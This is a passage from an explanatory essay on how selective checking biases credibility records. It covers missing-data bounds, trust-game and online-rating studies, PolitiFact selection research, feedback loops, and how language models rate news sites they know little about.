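When this condition holds, the way the checks came about doesn't affect how strongly the record supports one accuracy over another. In the editor's trial, a source with accuracy p has a probability of p(1 − p)² of getting one true verdict followed by two false ones. If the editor drops the source in 70% of such cases, the probability of the whole sequence, including the drop, is 0.7 × p(1 − p)². The 0.7 is the same for every value of p, so it cancels when comparing two values. The record supports an accuracy of one third over one of 80% by a factor of about 4.6, whether the editor stopped because of the bad results or had always planned three checks.

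Statisticians call this function of p the likelihood. A likelihood analysis can ignore the selection, but an estimate taken from it can still be biased. The value of p with the highest likelihood is the plain average, one third in this case, so it has the bias of the hot stove effect. The analyst can safely use the whole likelihood, for instance by combining it with a prior as a Bayesian does.

*On Random Sample Size, Ignorability, Ancillarity, Completeness, Separability, and Degeneracy* (Molenberghs, Kenward and colleagues, 2014) works through the same problem for medical trials. Its basic trial collects n results and then, depending on those results, either stops or collects n more. The stopping rule leaves the likelihood unchanged, but the plain average is biased. The bias fades as n grows, because even a trial that stops early then has plenty of data. It doesn't fade for a source that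 the editor drops after three checks, because that source's record stays at three.

They also examined an unbiased alternative to the plain average and found that its mean squared error was larger. A cruder method shows the same tradeoff. If the editor scored every source on only its first three checks, the scores would be right on average, but the standard error for an 80% accurate source would be 23 percentage points, even if the editor had 100 verdicts on file.

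When checkers act on hunches or tips they don't log, the labels are missing not at random, and this could produce the rates of 5% and 30%. For example, a checker might notice warning signs, such as a cropped photograph or a quotation with no named speaker, in 60% of a source's false claims and 10% of its true ones. If the checker investigates half of the claims with warning signs and none of the others, and files only the verdicts, then 30% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones are checked, with no record of why they were chosen.

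An unrecorded reason for checking a claim doesn't always do harm. *Ignorability for general longitudinal data* gives an example in which a hidden factor affects both an earlier result and the timing of the next observation, which is harmless as long as the factor doesn't affect the next result. For instance, checkers might hear that a newspaper has sacked a reporter for inventing quotations, and check the next month's stories by other reporters. If the rumour has no bearing on whether those stories are true, the labels are still missing at random. They would not be missing at random if the reporter still worked there and the checkers chose that reporter's stories without recording why.

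### What a record can't rule out

The file with 40 true verdicts, 60 false ones and 900 unchecked claims fits an 80% accurate source whose checkers followed hunches. It fits a 40% accurate source equally well if the checkers picked 10% of its claims at random. The two explanations differ only in how many unchecked claims are true, which is 760 in the first case and 360 in the second. *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) proves that for any model in which labels are missing not at random, there is another in which they are missing at random and which fits the observed data equally well. The good fit of a missing-at-random model is therefore not evidence that the labels are missing at random.

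The economist Charles Manski's response was to begin with no assumption at all about the missing cases. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, starts by splitting the quantity of interest into a part the data reveal and a part they don't. For a source's accuracy, the split is:

P(Y = 1) = P(Y = 1 | C = 1) × P(C = 1) + P(Y = 1 | C = 0) × P(C = 0)

Suppose checkers have covered 10% of a source's claims and found 80% of those true. Those true claims make up 8% of everything the source has claimed. The other 90% of its claims are unchecked, and anywhere from none to all of them could be true, so the source's overall accuracy lies somewhere between 8% and 98%.

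Every value in that range is compatible with the record, given suitable checking probabilities. For a source with 1,000 claims, of which checkers found 80 true and 20 false, four of the possibilities are:

| True accuracy | True claims checked | False claims checked |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 80 of 80 (100%) | 20 of 920 (2%) |
| 40% | 80 of 400 (20%) | 20 of 600 (3%) |
| 80% | 80 of 800 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
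| 98% | 80 of 980 (8%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |

Some of these are hard to believe, since it would be very strange for checkers to find every true claim and almost none of the false ones. But that judgement relies on knowledge about checkers that the 100 verdicts can't provide. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, proves that such bounds are as narrow as the data allow. The proof sets all the missing outcomes as low as possible, then as high as possible, and neither choice contradicts the data.

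The width of the range equals the share of claims that nobody checked, here 90 points. If the source publishes ten times as much and checkers still cover 10% of it, they will have 1,000 verdicts and the same range. To narrow the range to 10 points, they would have to check 90% of the claims. Polls have the same problem. Chooi cites a calculation by Dominitz and Manski for a poll with a reported margin of error of about 3 points. The margin rises to about 49 points if nothing is assumed about the views of people who didn't respond.

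Analysts can get a narrower range by making stronger assumptions, but this makes their conclusions less credible, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility." They can also narrow the range by asking about fewer claims. If checkers have covered 95 of a newspaper's 100 most-read stories and found 76 of them true, then between 76% and 81% of the 100 are true, however the checkers chose which stories to check. That range is useful, but it applies only to the most-read stories, not to the newspaper as a whole.

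It is sometimes possible to estimate the difference between two programs' accuracy rates even when each rate is very uncertain. Suppose two programs predict which of the 1,000 claims are true, and they disagree about only 30 of the 900 unchecked ones. On the other 870, they are both right or both wrong, so the missing labels can change the difference between their accuracy rates by at most 3 percentage points either way. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, take a related approach to comparing algorithms that make decisions about people, such as whom to grant a loan. For certain measures of accuracy and fairness, they can test whether some pattern of missing labels would put the algorithm in use among the best available. If no pattern would, they construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups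 of people and no less fair, whatever the missing labels are.

### What overlap adds

To get a single figure instead of a range, Liu and colleagues assume overlap and that the labels are missing at random. The checker with the warning signs shows why both assumptions are needed. Suppose this checker starts logging which claims have the signs. Of the 200 that do, 80 are true and 120 are false, and the checker picks half at random to check. The labels are now missing at random, because a claim's chance of being checked depends only on logged information, and the checks correctly show that 40% of these claims are true.

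The checker never investigates the 800 claims without warning signs, so we can conclude from the log only that the source's accuracy is between 8% and 88%. Further checks on suspicious claims would not narrow this range. If the checker also investigates a random 5% of the 800 claims, about 36 of those 40 should prove true, or 90%. Weighting the 40% rate for suspicious claims and the 90% rate for the others by the number of claims of each kind gives 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 90%, which is the correct 80%.

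Overlap is easier to verify than the assumption that labels are missing at random. Ulichney and Coston point out that data can partly test overlap, since an analyst can look for kinds of claim with few or no checks. The test is only partial because a small group of claims can go unchecked by chance. If every claim has a 5% chance of being checked, a group of 20 has a 36% chance of getting no checks.

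Without overlap, the missing labels have to be filled in using something other than data. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using the experts' judgement. Where the estimated chance of a label is below 5%, they treat the experts' usual decision as the outcome, assuming that experts who nearly always agree are probably right. For a fact-checker who skips whatever looks sound, this method would count all 800 claims without warning signs as true and give the source a score of 88%, which is much closer to 80% than the raw record's 40%. The assumption would be poor for an obscure source, though, because checkers may never have seen the claims they left unchecked.

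An audit floor, meaning a minimum chance that any claim is checked, is useful even if checkers otherwise follow unlogged hunches. Suppose every claim in the record with 80 true verdicts and 20 false ones had at least a 5% chance of being checked. If more than 400 of the 1,000 claims were false, we would expect checkers to have found more than 20 false ones. Ignoring chance variation, at least 600 claims are therefore true, which raises the lower end of the range for the accuracy rate from 8% to 60%.

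## What is known about who gets checked: trust games, online ratings and fact-checkers

The bias in a source's record depends partly on whether a bad result leads people to check the source less or more. Researchers have found evidence in trust games and online ratings that people check less after a bad result. Fact-checkers are more likely to check sources that are well known or that they already suspect.

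### Trust games

A player in a trust game receives some money and either keeps it or hands it to a stranger. If the player hands it over, the amount grows and the stranger decides whether to share it. A player who keeps the money never learns what the stranger would have done, so the labels are selective, as in the bail cases.

Players in trust games tend to expect too little of strangers. In *Trust versus Rationality*, Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer describe two of their early studies, in which $5 handed to a stranger became $20 and the stranger could give $10 back. Players expected 45% of strangers to give money back in one study, and 79% chose to. In the other, they expected 59%, and 90% chose to.

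Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010), in *Why So Cynical?*, tested whether missing feedback helps explain this pessimism. Participants watched short videos of people and decided whether to trust each one. Some participants then learned what every person had decided, some learned this only for the people they had trusted, and some learned nothing. Those who got feedback about everyone were less pessimistic than the other two groups.

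In *The Trust Gap*, the psychologist Jeremy Dean describes a study with 120 participants and 56 videos, in which a stake of €7.50 could grow to €30. Participants thought that 52% of the people they saw would share the money, when in fact 80% would. When participants received feedback about everyone, their estimate rose to 71%.

A shortage of evidence probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Someone who trusted a random half of the 56 people would have seen about 22 share and 6 keep everything, enough to suggest that more than 52% of strangers would share. But participants might have credited those results to their own skill at reading faces and kept assuming that the people they turned down were less trustworthy. If they thought only 25% of those people would have shared, their estimate for the whole group would be about 52%. A reader could make the same mistake with news sites by taking the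 accuracy of the few they use as proof that they choose well.

Another possible explanation is that people deliberately underestimate strangers' trustworthiness because misplaced trust does more harm than a missed opportunity. Fetchenhauer and colleagues mention this "better safe than sorry" theory in *If only we knew how trustworthy we are*, a later study of repeated trust games. But in the 2010 experiment, participants' estimates were too low even when they had a financial reason to be accurate. Full feedback also raised the estimates, so at least part of the pessimism seems to be a mistaken belief.

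The experiment is less informative about the score of any particular source, because each video showed a different person. Nobody built up a record, so participants were learning about strangers in general. This resembles a reader's first impression of an unfamiliar website more than a lasting low score for one website. The experiment also involved sharing money, which is different from telling the truth.

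Low expectations don't always stop people from trusting. In the two early studies, 64% and 56% of players handed over their money, although only 30% should have done so, given their expectations and the odds they would accept in a lottery. Dunning and colleagues attribute this to a social norm against insulting strangers by questioning their character. Because of this norm, players get feedback even about people they doubt. Few readers would feel they owed a website the same courtesy, so distrust may cut off more feedback there than in the laboratory.

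### Online ratings

Ratings of products and restaurants come closer to a shared trust score, because everyone sees the same average and each new customer can change it. In *How Endogenous Crowd Formation Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd*, Le Mens, Kovács and colleagues (2018) analysed more than 80 million online ratings and found that items with high averages tend to attract more new ratings than items with low ones. Their simulations showed that this pattern pushes averages down, especially for items with few ratings, which then rank too low.

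Suppose two books both deserve 4 stars, but by luck the first five ratings average 4.4 for one and 3.6 for the other. The lucky book then attracts 95 more ratings and the unlucky one only five. If the later ratings average 4 for both books, the lucky one ends up at 4.02 and the unlucky one at 3.8. A slightly worse book with a hundred ratings averaging 3.9 would rank above the unlucky one.

In *The Collective Hot Stove Effect* (2023), Le Mens, Kovacs and colleagues extended their earlier work with an online experiment and an analysis of more than 160 million ratings from Amazon, Yelp, Goodreads and Weedmaps, a site for cannabis businesses. In the collective effect, people avoid something because of other people's bad experiences. Early bad luck then does more damage, because a handful of disappointed customers can keep thousands of others away.

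These data sets, though large, don't show what causes the pattern. A good restaurant gets high ratings and also gets more customers through word of mouth, so it would collect more ratings even if nobody looked at its average. To show that the average itself attracts customers, researchers need to vary it while holding quality fixed, which is easier in an experiment. According to Psychological Science, which published the 2018 paper, participants in the paper's experiment saw ratings from different types of crowds, and the results supported the researchers' model.

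Ratings also differ from checks on claims. Customers choose things they expect to like, which can raise the average rating and hide some of the downward bias. Diners also know whether a meal was good, while someone who reads a false news story may never learn that it was false. More readers therefore produce more labels only if some of them investigate, or if their attention leads a fact-checker to do so.

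### Choosing whom to ask

People who don't learn whether advice was right can still judge an adviser by how often the adviser agrees with them. In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, Jaquiery and Yeung (2024) ran nine online experiments on this, with 360 participants in the final analysis. Participants first answered questions with help from two computer-generated advisers, one at a time. They then answered more questions, choosing which adviser to hear from for each one.

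In the "Dots" task, participants judged which of two boxes contained more dots, and never learned the answer. In the "Dates" task, they answered questions about when historical events had happened, and only some of them saw the correct answers while getting to know the advisers. The table shows how often participants chose the adviser named first in each row.

| Choice of adviser | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, feedback |
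|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate over less accurate | 57% | 45% | 67% |
| More agreeing over less agreeing | 61% | 63% | 52% |
| Accurate over agreeing | 54% | 49% | 83% |

The figures of 45%, 49%, 52% and 54% are close enough to half that chance could explain them. Feedback had its clearest effect in the bottom row, where it turned an even split into a strong preference for accuracy. On a timeline of the twentieth century, the accurate adviser's help cut participants' average error by almost 10 years, compared with about 1.5 for the agreeing adviser's. The even split without feedback also hid large differences between people, since some always picked the accurate adviser and others always picked the agreeing one.

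Agreement can be a reasonable guide to accuracy. Suppose a participant is right with probability q and an adviser with probability a, their errors are independent, and each question has two possible answers. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

chance of agreement = qa + (1 − q)(1 − a)

Participants in the Dots task were right 71% of the time, so an adviser who was right 80% of the time agreed with them on 62.6% of questions, and one who was right 60% of the time agreed on 54.2%. Over 60 questions with each adviser, the difference was about five agreements, enough for some participants to notice. In the Dates task, participants were right only 59% of the time and had 15 questions with each adviser. The expected difference was about half an agreement, which may be why, without feedback, they showed no preference for the more accurate adviser.

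If q is one half, every adviser agrees half the time, so agreement carries no information about accuracy. If q is below one half, accurate advisers agree less often than poor ones. For example, a reader with false beliefs about vaccines would agree least often with the most accurate medical sources. Jaquiery and Yeung also warn that agreement misleads people who share an adviser's biases.

These experiments test only part of the trust cycle. The researchers decided who got feedback, and every participant had the same number of questions with each adviser before choosing between them. The results show that feedback affects whom people consult, but not how much feedback people lose by consulting only those they trust. That loss is what would keep a source's record short.

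### What fact-checkers look for

Professional fact-checkers can investigate a source because they doubt it. Adair (2013), in *Principles of PolitiFact*, explained how the newsroom he founded chooses claims. Its staff search speeches, news stories, press releases, advertisements, social media posts and broadcast transcripts. They can't check everything, so they pick the most newsworthy and significant claims. They ask whether a statement:

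- rests on a fact that someone could verify
- may leave a misleading impression
- is significant, and more than a slip of the tongue
- is likely to be repeated by others
- would make a typical person wonder whether it is true

The question about repetition makes sources with large audiences more likely to be checked. The questions about misleading impressions and a typical person's doubts do the same for claims that seem wrong. This can lower a source's measured accuracy, as in the earlier example where 80% accuracy was measured as 40%. We can't tell from the criteria how large this effect is. Some implausible claims turn out to be true, and PolitiFact does publish "True" ratings.

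The criteria apply to individual claims, while Holan described a practice that applies to whole sources, in which people with a run of inaccurate statements have more of their statements checked. The two can reinforce each other, because a politician with several false verdicts may get more attention from fact-checkers, and a typical person may also be quicker to doubt what that politician says next.

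### Who gets checked in Congress

Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans*, counted how often PolitiFact checked each member of the US Congress from 2018 to 2021. They included the members it never checked, whom many earlier studies had left out. Their data consist of 2,170 "member-years" (one member in one year).

Members received an average of 0.379 checks per year, or about 820 checks in all. At that rate, a member would take more than 26 years to receive ten checks. But most members had no checks, and 20% of members received 90% of the total. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont received more checks than all the members from 22 states combined, while PolitiFact checked nobody from Arkansas, Nebraska, South Dakota or Wyoming.

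The researchers then used regression to separate the effects of party, leadership, news coverage, time in office, social media activity and the quality of what members posted. Leaders, a group that included recent presidential candidates, received about two more checks a year than otherwise similar members. Members with more coverage from the Associated Press, a news agency, also received more checks. Being a Republican was associated with only 0.033 extra checks a year, a difference that chance could easily explain.

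The 95% confidence interval for the party difference runs from −0.094 to 0.160. This rules out a gap of one check a year, but the average member received only 0.379 checks, so at the upper end Republicans would still receive more checks by about 40% of that average. The study is therefore much better evidence that fame matters than that party has no effect.

The results also concern checks per member, not per claim. A Senate leader who makes ten times as many public claims as a new member could receive ten times as many checks even if every claim were equally likely to be checked. The researchers accounted for the number of Facebook posts, which covers some of this difference but leaves out speeches and interviews. The sample excludes presidents, who may be the most affected by PolitiFact's interest in repeat offenders.

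A little-known member of Congress, such as a new representative from Nebraska, can end up with an empty record like that of the distrusted source B in the opening example, even if nobody distrusts them. Greene and colleagues add that if obscure members make different kinds of claims from famous ones, measures and automated tools built on PolitiFact's verdicts may not work for the obscure members.

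### The argument about party

Critics on the American right have long accused PolitiFact of picking on Republicans. The conservative journalist Mark Hemingway argued that either Republicans lie more than three times as often as Democrats or PolitiFact has a serious selection bias. Fact-checkers and some scholars accept that Republicans make more false claims.

In *Why Us and not Them?*, Andreottola and Louis-Sidois (2025) tried to infer the motives of the fact-checker PolitiFact from the verdicts it published from January 2009 to January 2013. They used an OpenAI model to identify each speaker's party. PolitiFact had checked about 2,200 statements by Republicans and 1,200 by Democrats. It rated 69% of the Republican statements and 56% of the Democratic ones as half true or worse, which the researchers counted as false.

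In their model, two politicians compete for votes, and a fact-checker can check only one of them. A politician who has no true fact to offer may invent a false one. If the checker exposes the invention, the politician loses the election and also suffers a "shame cost". The researchers first assume that the checker is neutral and wants only to catch as many false claims as possible.

If Republicans' claims were more often false, this checker would always check the Republican. The Republican, sure of getting caught, would stop inventing facts, and the checker would do better to check the Democrat instead. The situation is stable only when both sides' claims are equally likely to be false. This holds even if one party is more often short of true facts, because its politicians then invent facts less often when they lack true ones. The model therefore predicts equal shares of false claims, but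 PolitiFact's figures were 69% and 56%.

Two kinds of biased checker could produce the observed pattern. One gets more satisfaction from exposing a Democrat's false claim than a Republican's. This makes Democrats more careful, so their share of false claims falls. If F is the chance that a party's claim is false and v is the value of catching a Democrat relative to a Republican, the situation is stable when:

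v × F(Democrat) = F(Republican)

With the observed shares, v is 0.69/0.56, or about 1.23. In the model, Republicans also receive more checks only if they lack true facts more often and the penalty from shame is low. Andreottola and Louis-Sidois suggest that such a preference could be innocent, because PolitiFact's readers may lean left and so hear more claims from Democrats.

The other kind of checker strongly favours Democrats and enjoys confirming their true claims as well as exposing Republicans' false ones. Such a checker could also have produced the figures, as PolitiFact's critics would expect. The same verdicts could therefore reflect either a mild bias against Democrats or a strong bias in their favour.

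The model is an argument against only one version of neutrality, in which the checker cares only about finding falsehoods. A newsroom that follows Adair's questions also considers how significant a claim is and how far it will spread, and may keep checking a prominent politician after a rival has become more likely to say something false. The argument also depends on politicians changing their behaviour in response to checks. The researchers assume that the checker chooses between politicians but doesn't search harder for dubious claims on one side.

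Selection within each party could produce the same gap. The earlier odds formula implies that, if the two parties were equally accurate, checkers would have to favor false claims over true ones about 1.75 times as strongly for Republicans as for Democrats. If checkers favored false claims equally strongly for both parties, the gap would reflect a real difference in accuracy. A combination of unequal selection and unequal accuracy could also produce the gap.

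The Congress study is compatible with the earlier figures. It covers a different period, includes only members of Congress and adjusts for prominence, while Andreottola and Louis-Sidois compare raw totals. Their period also included the 2012 presidential race, when many more Republican candidates were prominent because Republicans had a crowded primary and President Obama had no serious challenger. This could explain much of the difference in the number of checks, but not by itself the difference in the share rated false.

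Chuai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?*, studied 35,014 statements that the American fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes had checked between 2008 and 2023. False statements were 20% more likely than true ones to mention leading politicians, 88.1% more likely to mention Democrats and 26.5% less likely to mention Republicans.

These figures reflect who is mentioned in false statements, not who made them, so they don't show that Democrats say more false things. A made-up story about a Democratic senator mentions a Democrat, whoever invented it. The false statements that mentioned politicians were also more hostile and more likely to favour Republicans, so many of them may have been attacks on Democrats. Anyone who builds a politician's record by searching for their name in fact-checks would count such attacks as the politician's own false statements.

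Chuai and colleagues also found that mentions of politicians in false statements peaked in the months before elections. They compared false and true statements that fact-checkers had already chosen to check, so the comparison can't show how likely a given statement was to be chosen. False rumours about Democrats may have been more common, or they may have spread further and so reached fact-checkers more often.

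### Websites without a rating

Prominence matters for whole websites too. The company NewsGuard scores news sites' credibility from 0 to 100 and considers sites below 60 untrustworthy. It bases the scores on journalistic practices, such as whether a site often publishes deceptive headlines, rather than on a count of true and false claims.

Rönnback, Emmery and colleagues (2025) used NewsGuard's ratings to study four search engines in *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression*. They report that NewsGuard covers about 12,000 domains and favours those with large audiences, so the many obscure sites are under-represented.

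The researchers collected more than 1.5 million results for searches about LGBTIQ+ people and issues in eight European countries. NewsGuard had ratings only for sites in English, French and German, so the researchers analysed only the 561,317 results from Britain, France and Germany. They dropped the other results, more than 60% of the total, which came from the Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, the Czech Republic and Hungary. A Polish news site had no rating because of its language, regardless of how many readers it had or how much they trusted it.

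Even in the three remaining countries, some results came from unrated sites. Mojeek, a British search engine that deliberately favours lesser-known sites, returned an average of 2.9 untrustworthy results on its first page, compared with 0.3 for Google. Rönnback and colleagues think such figures are probably too low, because they expect polarizing content to be more common on obscure sites. This is plausible, but the ratings can't confirm it. If the unrated sites were mostly careful local newspapers, the figures would make Mojeek look worse than it is.

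### Why a count of failures misleads

When some sources are checked far more than others, the total number of false verdicts is a poor measure of who is less accurate. In the PolitiFact data from 2009 to 2013, Republicans had about 1,500 false verdicts and Democrats about 670. The Republican total is 2.3 times as high, but the share of checked statements rated false is only 1.2 times as high, so most of the difference between the totals comes from Republicans being checked more often.

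The problem gets worse if the totals also determine whom to check next. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues studied this in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), using a model of software that decides where to send police based on past crime records. The model has one officer, two neighbourhoods and an urn of balls, with a different colour for each neighbourhood. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the neighbourhood of that colour and puts the ball back. Another ball of the same colour is added only if the officer discovers a crime there.

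In a fact-checking version of the model, two sources replace the neighbourhoods and false claims replace the crimes. The checker chooses a source with probability proportional to the number of its claims found false so far. Each claim found false makes the source more likely to be checked next, but a claim found true has no effect. Passing a hundred checks in a row therefore does nothing to lower a source's chance of being checked again.

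If both sources make false claims at the same rate, the checker never learns this. Each source's share of the checks settles at a random level, with odds that depend on the starting numbers. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely, and there is a 20% chance one source ends up with more than 90% of the checks. With ten of each colour, the split is usually less extreme, and each source's share has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points.

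If the rates differ at all, the worse source eventually gets all the checks. Ensign and colleagues give the example of two neighbourhoods with crime rates of 10% and 11%. The officer should divide visits almost equally between them, but in the long run goes only to the one with the higher rate, even though the officer's observations are always accurate.

The eventual runaway can take a very long time, however. Suppose one source is 90% accurate and the other 89%, and each starts with ten balls. Ignoring chance, the less accurate source would have to accumulate about 1.8 million balls before it received three quarters of the checks. If it were only 80% accurate, it would need about 90. So when two sources are almost equally accurate, early luck is a more realistic danger than the runaway.

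Crimes that residents report can weaken the loop, because reports come in regardless of where the officer is. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, the first neighbourhood should get about 48% of the visits. It gets about 38% if reports carry a tenth of the weight in the data and the officer's own discoveries carry the rest, and about 46% if both carry equal weight. But this calculation assumes that people report crime at its true rate everywhere. Readers' complaints about news stories are unlikely to be so even, because a widely read source has more people to complain about it. The researchers also showed how to change the data going into such a system so that it can learn the true rates.

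A rate avoids the model's main mistake by counting true verdicts as well as false ones. If one source has 1 false verdict in 10 checks and another has 110 in 1,000, the second has 110 times as many false verdicts but nearly the same rate (11% versus 10%). But a rate corrects only for the number of checks, so it can still have the biases described earlier, which come from how people choose the claims and when they stop checking.

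### Finding the direction of the loop

None of these studies of fact-checkers tests whether a false verdict makes another check of the same source more likely. Greene and colleagues counted checks without looking at the verdicts, and the other two studies looked only at statements that fact-checkers had checked. Holan's account of PolitiFact's habits suggests that false verdicts lead to more checks, but it includes no numbers. A simple comparison of politicians can't answer the question, because famous politicians are likely to have both more checks and more false verdicts.

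A platform or newsroom could measure how a verdict affects later checking by logging every check and each source's audience and output. It would then compare how soon a source is checked again after a true verdict and after a false one, when its audience and output are about the same. It should also record why checkers chose each claim, since a false verdict might not change how often they check a source but might lead them to look for its weakest claims.

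When a fact-checking organisation rates a site's claim false, readers who see the verdict may stop opening the site's articles and so stop flagging errors, while the fact-checking team may start reading the site every morning. Whether the site then gets more checks or fewer depends on which response is larger.

Correcting a score in the wrong direction can make it less accurate. In the earlier editor's trial, the average score was 2.4 points too low when good results brought more checks, and 2.4 points too high when bad results did. An editor who assumed the first case and added 2.4 points to every score would double the error if the second were true. Anyone who wants to correct the scores therefore has to measure the direction of the error in each setting first.

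## How AI systems rate sources with little or no record

An AI system that searches the web will often find pages from sites that nobody has checked. It may abstain by reporting that it has no rating, guess from clues such as the site's name, or give a low score because it found no information about the site. Whoever uses the rating next can see from an abstention that the record is empty, but cannot distinguish a guess or a low score from a rating based on hundreds of checks.

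Two models can rate the same site differently. In the earlier example, which comes from *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* by Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, Llama 3.3 rated gooddaytemple.com low for lack of information. Google's Gemma 3 rated it medium and described it as an established Californian charity with a good rating from a charity evaluator. According to the paper, Gemma made this up.

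### When models can abstain

In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2025) asked nine language models to rate the credibility of 7,523 news sites from their web addresses alone. Each model had to give a rating from 0 to 1, or answer −1 if it had no knowledge of the site. The models were GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4 and o1-mini from OpenAI, three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, and two of Google's Gemini models.

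All nine models abstained more often on less popular sites, and only 3,077 of the sites (40.9%) received a rating from all nine. Within each company's range, larger models tended to abstain more and smaller ones made more errors. Five of the nine models, for example, confused aldf.com, the site of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, with the Animal Legal Defense Fund. Models also sometimes rated sites they had failed to identify. A small model can therefore appear to cover more sites than a large one because it gives mistaken ratings where the large one abstains.

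Abstention can rise steeply as a site's popularity falls. In an older study, *LLMs Left, right, and center*, Hernandes and Corsi (2024) asked a late-2023 version of GPT-4 to place 5,877 sites on a scale from far left to far right. The model left 93.3% of low-popularity sites unclassified, compared with 32.3% of the most popular group. When they asked the model for its reasons on 50 of the unclassified sites, it classified two and cited a lack of information for the other 48.

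GPT-4's task was to judge political bias rather than credibility, but the results also suggest that a missing rating should not be treated as a low one. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) rated 57% of all the sites in the study as highly credible, and 56% of those that GPT-4 left unclassified. GPT-4's lack of information about a site was therefore almost unrelated to whether the site was highly credible. A program that scored every unclassified site as low would have marked down 2,198 highly credible ones. However, all these sites were prominent enough for MBFC to rate. Sites that no one has rated could be worse on average, so these results don't establish what starting score they should get.

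Abstaining can also make the news media look more polarised than they are to anyone who relies only on the classified sites. GPT-4 left 75% of centrist sites unclassified, compared with 39% of left-wing and 50% of right-wing ones. By MBFC's ratings, 71% of all the sites were centrist, but only 54% of those GPT-4 classified were. The pattern remained when Hernandes and Corsi accounted for popularity, so the labels are missing not at random if popularity is the only other information available about the sites.

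### Guessing from names and homepages

A model that sees some of a site's content has more evidence to use, but it may rely on how the site looks. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 the homepage text of 2,302 news sites and asked them to label each site reliable or unreliable. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the sites NewsGuard considers unreliable. But GPT-4o mini also gave the unreliable label to 33% of the sites NewsGuard considers reliable. Loru and colleagues suggest that a homepage may not show everything NewsGuard considers, such as how a site handles corrections.

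Suppose a platform used a model with this error rate on 1,000 new sites, of which 800 were reliable. Even if the model rejected all 200 unreliable sites, it would also reject 264 reliable ones, which is more than half of the sites it rejected. If the platform then hid all the rejected sites, few people would be able to notice the errors.

The models also listed keywords to explain their ratings. "Local news" was common for sites they labelled reliable, while "Trump" and "deep state" were common for those they labelled unreliable. A model's explanation can differ from the process behind its answer, so these lists don't prove what produced the ratings. But all three models mislabelled reliable right-leaning sites more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones.

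Some of Llama 3.3's ratings of new sites are guesses based on the name alone. It rated witneygazette.com medium because the name suggested a local newspaper for Witney, a town in Oxfordshire. Eldifrawi and colleagues say this guess was wrong, and MBFC rates the site high. The model also took migrationcenter.co.uk for an immigration service and rated it medium, while MBFC rates it low. Guesses like these can underrate an honest site with an unhelpful name or overrate a dishonest one with a well-chosen name.

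Asking a second model may not reveal the mistake. Yang and Menczer found an average rank correlation of 0.79 between the ratings of different models, but only 0.50 between the models and human experts. (A correlation of 1 means two raters put the sites in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated.) They suggest that the models agree because they learned from much of the same text. If so, several models could give the same site the same wrong rating.

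### What a low rating does inside a search system

Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, tested what happens when an AI system uses source ratings to check claims. Their data set, CONFACT, includes 611 claims for which a Google search found both supporting and opposing pages, as judged by GPT-4. The system picks the five most relevant passages from the retrieved pages and gives them to a language model, which determines whether the claim is true.

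Source ratings can enter at each of these steps:

- **Retrieval:** the system discards pages from low-rated sources.
- **Ranking:** it adds 0.8 times the source's credibility score, which lies between 0 and 1, to each passage's relevance score.
- **Answering:** it gives the model a description of the source along with each passage.

One version of the system gave no rating to sources that MBFC had not covered. In another, a language model wrote a description of each of these sources, based on ten of its article titles, its Wikipedia entry and answers to 42 web queries. For the retrieval step, a model was also prompted to turn the description into a single word: high, medium or low.

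The prompt has no "unknown" option. It allows the model to choose "low" if there is "virtually no information" or if the details look highly suspicious. A site that nobody has written about can therefore get the same label as one with signs of fraud, and the system then discards its pages before they reach the answering model.

The same prompt's definition of a highly credible source includes having few or no failed fact checks. In the paper's sample description, Oxford University Press has no record of failed fact checks. A new website has no failed fact checks either, but the prompt still allows it to receive a low rating.

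The table shows the percentage of the 611 claims that each model judged correctly when it answered without first writing out its reasoning. The models are small versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2 and Mistral. "Gaps filled" means the system generated its own information about sources that MBFC did not cover.

| Use of source information | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 78.4% | 77.6% |
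| Discarding pages, MBFC only | 71.5% | 78.4% | 77.7% |
| Discarding pages, gaps filled | 67.1% | 78.1% | 75.5% |
| Ranking, MBFC only | 67.8% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| Ranking, gaps filled | 70.0% | 77.4% | 77.3% |
| Descriptions, MBFC only | 73.2% | 79.2% | 79.9% |
| Descriptions, gaps filled | 75.0% | 79.1% | 80.0% |

Discarding pages based on MBFC's ratings made almost no difference. When the system also discarded pages based on its own ratings, Llama 3.1 got 26 fewer claims right than with no source information, and Mistral got 13 fewer. The generated descriptions did no harm when the answering model could read them in full. Ge and colleagues think that reducing a description to one label or number loses information, and that discarding pages can remove evidence the model needs. A full description can include the fact that little is known about a source, which is lost if the description is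 reduced to "low".

These figures are weak evidence about unknown sources in particular. Ge and colleagues don't report how many sources got a low rating for lack of information, so other rating errors may have caused the drop. In one of their examples, a generated description instead made a source look too reliable. The accuracy figures are also unimpressive, because a program that always answered "no" would have been right on 486 of the 611 claims, or 79.5%. But for Llama 3.1 and Mistral, the methods rank in the same order on a second measure that gives equal weight to the "yes" and "no" claims.

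### Rating a site from its articles

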